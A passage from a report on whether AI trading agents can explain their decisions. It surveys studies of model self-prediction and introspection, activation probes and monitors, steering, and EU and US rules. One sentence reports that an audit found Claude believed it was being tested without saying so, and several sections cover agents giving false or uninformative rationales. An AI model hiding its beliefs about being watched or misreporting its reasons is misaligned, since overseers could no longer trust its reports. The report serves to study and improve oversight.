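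| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

By the formula above, the average self-advantage is about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. But before the training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer.

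The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. An outside model that had memorised the old behaviour would have no obvious way to predict the new behaviour.

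Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reading off the property they were asked about. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when the output was longer, as when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. An approval agent that replies with a single word might be able to simulate its verdict. One that calls tools and writes several paragraphs first is closer to the longer tasks, so the fund would do better to run it than to ask it to predict its verdict.

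The self-advantage also disappeared on the questions most like a client's, such as "Did the broker's upgrade change your verdict?" Asked to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Song and colleagues looked for self-knowledge in 21 open models with no special training. They compared the probabilities each model gave to paired sentences that differed in grammaticality, then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The researchers found no such effect. A model's answers predicted another model's probabilities about as well as the similarity between the two would suggest, and being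 the same model gave no further advantage.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training. For a trading agent without such training, the results of Song and colleagues are a reason to distrust statements like "this was a close call". The agent may say this even if it gave the order a 98% probability of approval. If the token probabilities are available, an investigator should read them instead of asking the agent.

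*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports another negative result.

The experiment comes from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). Four models judged whether sentences had been written at a low or a high temperature. According to the survey, published in 2026, they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. But this result is weak evidence about whether a model can identify its reasons for a trade, because software applies the temperature after the model has produced its probabilities. The model could detect the temperature only indirectly, from improbable words in its text.

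### Reporting how it weighs the inputs

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking which input matters most. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two condos that differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100, and preferred the option with the higher total

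$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, put on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights each model had learned from a fresh set of choices. In separate sessions, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the learned ones:

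| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models scored low, so common sense cannot be the main explanation. The further training also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

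With a correlation of 0.54, the reports are still often wrong. If the weights and reports followed a joint normal distribution, the reports would put two attributes in the right order about 68% of the time, and 77% at a correlation of 0.75.

Even if an agent reports its weights perfectly, a reader may not be able to tell from them which input decided a particular trade. In the earlier example, the specialist with the least credit could account for most of the Ether position. Similarly, an agent could truthfully say that it gives earnings the most weight, but if two stocks had similar earnings and very different momentum, momentum could still have decided which one it bought.

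The experiment had no outsider, and Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training the models to make certain choices may also have trained them to describe those choices correctly. An outsider with the records might estimate the learned weights very well, since the researchers' own estimates came from a simple regression on the models' choices. A fund could run a similar regression on its agent's past orders if the inputs varied enough to separate their effects.

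People have similar trouble explaining their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour no better than an observer could, because both rely on the same ideas about what usually causes it. In later studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly swapped the photograph a person had chosen for one they had rejected, and many people explained why they had picked it. People can sometimes describe their reasons more accurately. Plunkett and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the weights people said they gave to different factors had a correlation of about 0.80 with the weights behind their choices. The stocking and photograph studies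 show that people can sincerely give a fluent explanation that they have invented, so a false rationale from an agent need not be a lie. They don't establish that models go wrong for the same reasons.

### Noticing an injected concept

In 2025 experiments at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey tested a different kind of self-knowledge. He added the numerical pattern for a concept to a Claude model's internal activity as it ran, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The model couldn't have found the concept by reading its context, because it wasn't there.

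This is evidence that a model's reports can sometimes depend on its internal state, but naming a concept falls far short of explaining a trade. An approval agent that has just read about an upgrade could correctly report that it is processing that concept, even if the upgrade had no effect on its verdict. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) separates research on detecting outside tampering from research on whether models can predict their own outputs. A client's question about a changed input belongs to the research on prediction.

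### Explaining one decision

In their experiments on whether explanations help others predict a model's decisions, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 at the low end and 4.3 for GPT-5 at the high end. For Claude 4.5, the model's own explanations removed 30.2% of the prediction errors, compared with 28.0% for explanations from other families.

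The advantage is consistent but small. Across the five families, the substitute explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The outside models were also at a disadvantage, because each explained its own answer without using the other model's past decisions. An outside model given a few hundred of the approval agent's orders might explain the agent's decisions as well as the agent does, or better.

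Training can produce a much larger advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained one copy of Qwen and one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be. The trained Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, the trained Llama 58.1%, and an untrained Qwen 8.9%.

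Removing a hint is much like removing the broker's upgrade, so this is the strongest evidence that a trading agent could learn to answer but-for questions about itself. However, part of the gap between Qwen and Llama arises because they had to pick Qwen's new answer from several options, which a copy of Qwen can do by answering the question itself. The scores were closer when the models only had to predict whether the answer would change, with Qwen scoring 87.0 and Llama 70.5 on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. This smaller gap is the better guide for an approval agent because it has only two possible verdicts.

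Guo and colleagues found that explanation training need not go out of date when a developer changes the model. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for drifting from that behaviour, but some drift still occurred. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgements, and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better.

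The researchers also trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen's resulting explanations still described its own behaviour more accurately than Llama's, though their accuracy about Qwen fell from 88% to 69%. So a fund might be able to reuse explanation data after a modest model update. But each model in the study learned to explain only one kind of cue, and a trading order can depend on dozens.

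### When the questions are more varied

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. An investigating model searched other models' responses for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Each experiment became a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less.

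They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the pair Li and colleagues had used, to answer such questions about themselves and about each other. Each model had 23,944 training examples about each target. The questions came directly after the original conversation, as they would if a client asked the agent in the same session. On well over a thousand new questions per target, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. A version of Qwen trained to keep its ordinary behaviour almost unchanged did no better, so drift during training probably doesn't explain the result.

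Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. Privileged access may be fragile. Or the questions may have been so varied that both models were still learning Qwen's general habits, in which case an advantage from self-knowledge might appear only with more data.

The same study shows what can happen if a fund questions an untrained model. In one test, users asked whether someone had behaved badly and added their own opinion. The researchers then asked whether removing that opinion would have changed Qwen3-8B's answer:

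| Who answered | Said yes when it would have | Said yes when it would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcript | 67% | 12% |

The untrained model answered yes every time, so its answers contained no information. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no. An agent that always gave the same answer would sometimes be right about the broker's upgrade, and a client who asked about only one order couldn't detect the pattern. Before relying on such answers, a fund should ask about some inputs it already knows made no difference. Opus is far more capable than Qwen3-8B, so its better score doesn't show that outsiders have an advantage in general, but a fund can choose a more capable outsider.

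### An experiment on trading logs

To find out whether a trading agent explains its orders better than an outsider could, a fund would need complete logs and continued access to the exact model that made the decisions. For each order, it would choose an edit, such as deleting the upgrade, and ask whether the edit would change the verdict. Thirty reruns with the edit and thirty without would supply the correct answer, using the same thresholds as Karvonen and colleagues. The explainers would answer before seeing any reruns, and the fund would make three comparisons:

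| Explainer | Compared with | What a higher score for the first would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, same session | Original model, log only | The session holds useful information that the log lacks |
| Original model, log only | Equally capable model, same log | The original model has an advantage, perhaps from similarity |
| Original model, log only | Near twin of the original, same log | The advantage goes beyond similarity |

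With a second agent built on a different model, the fund could swap the roles and apply the self-advantage formula. The fund should also include edits that have no effect, to catch models that always output yes.

A smaller advantage takes more questions to detect. Under the earlier formula for comparing two rates, telling 75% accuracy from 60% takes about 152 questions per explainer. Telling 78% from 75%, which is closer to the gaps that Mayne, Kang and colleagues found, takes about 3,130. Giving every explainer the same questions should reduce both numbers.

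Karvonen and colleagues have run most of this experiment, but mainly on ordinary chat; about 9% of the prompts came from agent transcripts. None of these studies used trading logs. Trading would add long tool histories and overlapping inputs, such as earnings and upgrades, which could make the task harder for the outsider or too hard for both models. Karvonen and colleagues spent $1 to $2 on a complete investigation of one behaviour, so cost need not prevent a trial on a simple approval agent. Sixty reruns per question would cost much more for an agent that makes dozens of model and tool calls before each verdict.

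## Evidence from inside the model

An investigator who has the model's parameters can record the numbers the model computes as it reads an order and check whether they represent the upgrade, the earnings or the momentum. The investigator then doesn't have to rely on what the agent says about itself. This evidence matters more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

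### Reading a concept from activations

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long, and each layer of the model updates it and passes it on to the next. A single number in the list usually has no obvious meaning. Researchers at Anthropic studying Claude 3 Sonnet worked from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across the whole list that can be present more or less strongly.

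A probe is a small classifier that looks for one such pattern. Given activations $h$, it calculates

$$p=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ using labelled examples. To build a probe for positive earnings, the fund would collect activations from prompts with and without good results.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, build a monitor for agents from probes that read the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step. One probe estimates whether the step needs a tool, and it was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Another rates the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high. It was right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time, only slightly better than the scores of about 89% and 87% it would have got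 by always answering "low". The more useful result is that it caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

They also ran the probes on a five-step trading episode from a different benchmark. The risk probe gave the step that placed an order a 98% probability of being high-risk. But it also rated the steps that looked up the order and checked the account as high-risk, although neither changes anything.

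The tool-need probe was trained on the correct next step in each example, which was not always the step the model took. In a replay, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. In about three quarters of those failures, the probe had detected from the model's activations that a tool was needed.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only the concept someone trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns its own list of patterns, called features, from a model's activations. In the version that Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, an earlier paper with the same main title, describe, the calculation is

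$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z.$$

The first step expands the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature, and ReLU turns negative entries into zeros. The second step tries to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

which penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one token.

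The Barclays monitor applies its probes to features instead of raw activations. This lets a reviewer see which features contributed to a warning, but it is less accurate than probing the raw activations, which identified the need for a tool 81.8% and 81.0% of the time. The leading features for tool need have labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", so a reviewer learns little from them about why the agent needed a tool.

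Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, adapted an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B to finance. They chose 46 economic topics, had a language model write texts about each, and kept the 7,278 of the autoencoder's 131,072 features that responded most strongly and selectively to those texts. They then had Gemma predict the direction of 14 economic quantities from newspaper articles. One article reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a fund client and was cutting about 200 jobs. Features for passive investing stood out when the question was about the S&P 500, and features for human resources stood out when it was about employment.

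Because an active feature may have no effect on the answer, the researchers also calculated a score for each feature $j$:

$$c_j=\sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}},\qquad \ell=\log\frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})}.$$

Here $z_{js}$ is the feature's activation at token $s$, and the derivative measures how much a tiny increase in that activation would change the prediction. In forecasts of business investment, corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the total size of the scores.

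They compared these scores with the weights Gemma gave when asked which topics mattered. The results are more mixed than the "stark disconnect" the paper describes. The scores and weights agreed substantially for some forecasts, but for four quantities the correlation was not statistically significant. Both were averages over many articles, and the self-reported weights came from a separate prompt with a menu of topics, so the comparison doesn't show how well Gemma could explain any single forecast.

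A newer method produces sentences instead of scores. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithfulness, so an investigator should treat each description as a lead to test.

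### Was the concept present, or did it cause the approval?

Suppose the approval agent runs on an open model and answers with a single word, so its token probabilities give the approval rates in the earlier table. A feature labelled "positive earnings" is strongly active when the agent approves the order. This is evidence that the model encoded the earnings news, which is expected because the headline is in its prompt.

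To find out whether the feature affected the verdict, the investigator has to intervene. They set the feature to zero wherever it is active, let the model compute the remaining layers, and read the new probability of approval. These are invented results for the original agent and for another that follows a standing instruction to approve small orders:

| Feature set to zero | Agent that weighs the evidence | Agent that approves small orders |
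|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive earnings | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Broker upgrade | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated feature of similar strength | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A probe for positive earnings could give the same reading for both agents. Only the interventions distinguish them.

Because the earnings and the upgrade overlap, removing one feature at a time understates their effect, as it did with deleted inputs. Scores based on derivatives have the same weakness. On the logarithmic scale that Chen and colleagues use, removing either feature alone lowers the first agent's approval by 0.46, while removing both lowers it by 3.58. Even if the scores predicted each single removal perfectly, their sum would be only about a quarter of the joint effect.

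The last row of the table is a control. It removes an irrelevant feature, because any large change to the activations might disturb the verdict. A test of the monitor can also be mistaken for a test of the agent. Tatsat and Shater set the ten leading features for GPT-OSS to zero, which reversed 4 of 10 of the probe's predictions about whether a tool was needed. They acknowledge that showing an effect on the model's own tool calls would require intervening while the model generates its output.

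If removing the feature has no effect, the headline could still have influenced the verdict through other features. Deleting the headline from the prompt removes its influence through every feature, so a rerun without it more directly answers a client who asks whether the order would have passed without the earnings. Internal interventions could be more useful when the prompt contains nothing to delete, for example when the model may have relied on something it memorised about the company in training.

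Ren and colleagues rank model inspection above reruns as audit evidence, and below only outside confirmation such as a broker's records. That ranking is reasonable if the concern is whether the agent could have misreported the evidence. But a probe reading is weaker evidence of what caused the trade than a rerun with the input deleted.

### Steering financial decisions

Steering adds a feature's direction $d_j$ to the activations, with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

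$$h'=h+\alpha d_j.$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts it. The concept injections described earlier also add a direction, but to see whether the model notices.

Chen and colleagues had Gemma choose between US Treasuries and a fund tracking the S&P 500. As they strengthened a feature for risk aversion, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they told the model in the prompt to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, the probability changed in sudden jumps, and features for unrelated topics also changed.

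They then offered the model two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Risk aversion shouldn't affect this choice, and steering the feature never changed the model's correct answer. But a strong enough instruction in the prompt made it pick the $7 million project. An investigator who adds "be more risk-averse" to a trading agent's prompt may therefore change much more than its attitude to risk. Part of steering's advantage comes from the design, because adding one direction at one layer leaves most other features at that layer unchanged, even if features in later layers change.

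In another experiment, Gemma classified 67.6% of about 2.1 million company news alerts as positive for the share price. Subtracting a positive-sentiment feature lowered this figure to 58.4%, and adding the feature raised it to 77.4%. Subtracting it also improved the Sharpe ratio of a simulated trading strategy from 4.24 to 4.51.

These experiments show that a concept can change a model's financial choices, but not that it produced the original choice. Adding risk aversion may make an agent refuse an order even if risk aversion had no part in an earlier refusal. Even the subtraction experiment does more than remove the feature, because it also pushes the activations away from positive sentiment in alerts where the feature was inactive.

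In the 2025 Barclays paper, Tatsat and Shater steered a feature for credit risk while Gemma 2B rated the sentiment of financial statements. The number of "very positive" statements the model classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. But they compared this only with no steering, so steering another feature might have produced the same improvement.

### Following a path through the model

Patching can locate the components of a model where a piece of information matters. The investigator runs the model with and without the earnings headline, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the approval returns. Tatsat and Shater used a version of this on GPT-2 Small and found the largest effects in layers 8 and 10. But in the example they print, revenue is growing in both prompts, and the only difference is whether the share price "will likely increase"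 or "decrease". The comparison therefore can't isolate how the model handles the business news.

An attribution graph maps more of the path from prompt to output. In Anthropic's (2025) method, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute built from interpretable features. For one prompt, they calculate each active feature's direct contribution to later features and to the output, then drop the weak links. For the approved order, the graph might run from the words of the headline to "positive earnings", then to "reason to buy", and finally to "approve". Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers check it by changing those features in the original model. The graph also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it wouldn't explain why the model attended to the headline.

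A decision may involve hundreds of active features, and testing them all would take a long time. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour. An investigator could use those connections to choose which features to test first.

Recent work suggests that the substitute network may be unnecessary. Researchers had largely stopped interpreting neurons, the model's own small computing units, because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts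 at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when that neuron fires doesn't mention John. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through neurons.

If these results hold up, a fund could examine an approval without first training an autoencoder, but it would still have to intervene on the model to establish what caused the approval. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so if the fund switched off one "earnings" neuron and saw no change, that would prove very little.

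### When the agent acts over many steps

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried most of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B, running as an agent that navigated live websites. The agent had to choose each action from a list, but in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions it chose something that wasn't on the list, such as a search box the page didn't have.

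Before the agent had written anything, a probe could separate invented actions from valid ones with an AUC of 0.80, meaning that, given one of each, it would rank the invented one as more suspicious 80% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. In the study's mix of actions, that would reduce the share of invented actions from 32.6% to about 9.6%, with roughly half of those caused by the steering.

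The steering shows that the direction affected the agent's actions, but not why the agent invented actions. The probe and the steering both became much less effective when the researchers changed the list's format. Changing the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the invented actions. A ready-made autoencoder didn't help, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions were mostly unrelated to the behaviour.

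Repeated information was another obstacle. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could still recover its choice from its history after the researchers scrambled the list. A trading agent could similarly see the same earnings in a headline, a saved note and an earlier rationale.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched runs by removing the action the agent had chosen. This produced an invented action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. An investigator studying a trade would do better to freeze the context at a single step and intervene there, though this measures only a direct effect.

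### What an investigator would need

These methods require access to the model's internals. A Robinhood customer whose agent runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't read the model's activations, although the provider could. Running the same log through an open model would show only what the open model computes. The finance studies above examined the internals of models with at most 27 billion parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the neuron results extend to the labs' closed models.

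Ordinary decision logs don't contain activations, which take up a lot of space. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 200 kilobytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a run of 20,000 tokens. A fund that hasn't saved the activations has to recompute them, which requires the exact text and model.

The labels also depend on people's choices. The feature that Chen and colleagues used for risk aversion has a much broader public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts". Their 46 topics include equity markets and revenue growth, but none covers an instruction to approve small orders. If that instruction had determined the decision, a chart of the topics' shares would still add up to 100% and attribute the decision to economic concepts.

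## Whether explanations help reviewers, clients and supervisors

A faithful explanation may not help a client predict what the agent would do with a different order. Researchers who study how people use explanations therefore test what readers can do with an explanation, as well as whether they find it convincing.

### Predicting the decision on a changed input

The main test is counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's decision when the input changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed it for explanations that models write in ordinary language. The paper scores an explanation on precision (whether the predictions people draw from it are correct) and generality (how varied the inputs it covers are). "I approve any order under $50,000" is more general than "I approved this order because it was only $20,000 of Ford stock",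 but it is precise only if the agent does approve such orders.

As in the experiments by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, the predictions come in two phases, first without the explanation and then with it, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes as

$$\hat y^{(1)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,x_{\text{cf}}),\qquad \hat y^{(2)}_{\text{cf}}=P(x,y,e,x_{\text{cf}}).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the model's answer, $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the changed input, and $e$ is the explanation. The predictor $P$ can be a person or another language model. For the approval agent, a client would see the order, the approval and the same order without the broker's upgrade, then guess the agent's verdict on the changed order. The client would then read the agent's rationale and guess again.

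Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test on 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general knowledge questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" After the volunteers read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The accuracy figures come from 700 questions, 100 for each of seven ways of changing the original. Detecting a true gain of two percentage points would take about 9,200 independent predictions in each phase, by the earlier formula for comparing two rates. Comparing each person's two guesses directly would take fewer, but the study still provides little evidence that the explanations improved people's predictions much. Their confidence rose far more, which is the more worrying result for a fund that sends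 rationales to clients.

The results also depended on how the question changed:

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| New version written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |

The questions in the first row are the closest to what a client would ask about a trade. They had the form "If A were not B but C, would...?", much like "If there had been no upgrade, would the agent have approved?" Even with the explanation, the volunteers answered fewer than half of them correctly.

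The volunteers' written reasons suggest why. An explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. It didn't help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation never mentioned. Similarly, a rationale that cites only earnings wouldn't help a client who asks about the upgrade. Some explanations misled volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct guess to a wrong one.

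### When the reader is another language model

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The models could decline to guess when they thought the answer couldn't be inferred, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. A fund that tests its explanations on language models could therefore badly overestimate how much they help clients.

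Language models don't always benefit either. Karvonen and colleagues had five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Ordinary explanations from that other model didn't help. Explanations from a model trained to explain itself helped the weaker of the five models but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

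That seems to conflict with the gains of 11% to 37% found by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, who also used language models as readers. But their cases were short lists of facts about a person or a situation, while Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found that the type of task mattered. Explanations made a model's news summaries easier to predict, but left much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions. An agent that approves orders from a handful of data fields is probably closer to the short lists of facts. One that searches the news and takes thirty steps is closer to the conversations, and its explanations may be of little use for predicting what it will do.

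### Studies of trades, loans and misplaced trust

Few studies have tested explanations of trades on people. In *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, Portelli (2026) showed explanations of trading agents to 12 people with varying trading experience. The agents traded the 30 Dow Jones stocks, learned by trial and error, and weren't language models. Portelli calculated influence scores for the agents' inputs, then had a language model turn the scores into a written account. The participants found the charts and text together clear, moderately trustworthy and helpful, and the text was especially useful for reconstructing what the agent had done.

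Those ratings measure plausibility, so a participant could rate an explanation as perfectly clear and still mispredict the agent's next trade. The study, with only 12 participants, is also too small to show whether novices and experienced traders need different explanations.

*Agentic CBR in Action* (Salimi, Wiratunga and Corsar) describes a chatbot designed to tell rejected loan applicants what would get them approved. A language model runs the conversation, but a separate classifier makes the lending decision and checks every proposed change, so the language model doesn't have to predict the outcome. Another component removes advice nobody can follow, such as being five years older. The paper describes a planned study of how the chatbot affects applicants' trust but has no results from people yet.

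Earlier research outside trading shows that explanations can lead people to accept bad decisions. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues published experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

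Neither study used rationales from a modern language model, and a compliance officer may read more sceptically than the people in these experiments. A fund can test its own reviewers by including orders with known faults among those they review, such as a position above the limit or an "upgrade" that isn't in the source feed. If reviewers who see the agent's rationale catch fewer faults than those who see only the evidence, the fund should show the rationale later in the review or leave it out.

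### Duties to keep records and duties to explain

A firm can comply with record-keeping rules without being able to explain its trades. SEC Rule 17a-4, for example, sets how long and in what form American brokers must keep their records. Ren and colleagues point out that such rules and the order audit trail let a supervisor reconstruct what a firm ordered, when, and on whose instruction. When people or coded rules made the decision, a supervisor could get the reason from them, but when a language-model agent makes it, the audit trail records the order without the reason for it.

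In the EU, the main rules are MiFID II, the law on investment services, and RTS 6, its detailed, binding standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Neither mentions AI. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which gives non-binding guidance on how supervisors should apply these rules.

Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer decides any detail of an order other than where to send it, including whether to place it. An investment firm's approval agent would therefore probably be covered, even if a trader signs off on each order. An agent that only points out opportunities to a trader falls outside the definition if the execution isn't algorithmic.

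The duty to explain comes from a modest requirement in Article 2 of RTS 6 that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. From this, ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their decisions. This duty concerns how the system works in general. A firm could describe its approval agent's inputs, instructions and limits very well without knowing whether the upgrade or the earnings led to a particular approval.

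A firm must retest an algorithm after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The firm must also timestamp, approve and record the change. A reworded prompt or a new version of a vendor's model can easily meet that definition. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The firm remains responsible even if it buys the model from a vendor, so it needs a contract that gives it enough information to show that it complies.

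ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which is subject to annual review. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and their providers to keep those logs for at least six months (Article 19). An agent that is not high-risk may still have to meet the Act's transparency requirements if it deals directly with customers.

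American bank regulators have left more open. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though banks are still expected to determine suitable controls for them through their ordinary risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. In an accompanying bulletin, the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI.

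The OCC (2026) then addressed agents directly in a framework it gave its examiners on 4 November. The framework is for what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It covers banks' market activities and has a component on documentation and auditability. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework creates no new requirements for banks. However, it states that the complexity and opacity of these systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

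FINRA, which regulates brokers, warns in its 2026 oversight report that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be difficult to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used. This would help with a later rerun, but the advice is again about keeping records.

### What a client, a risk officer and an auditor each need
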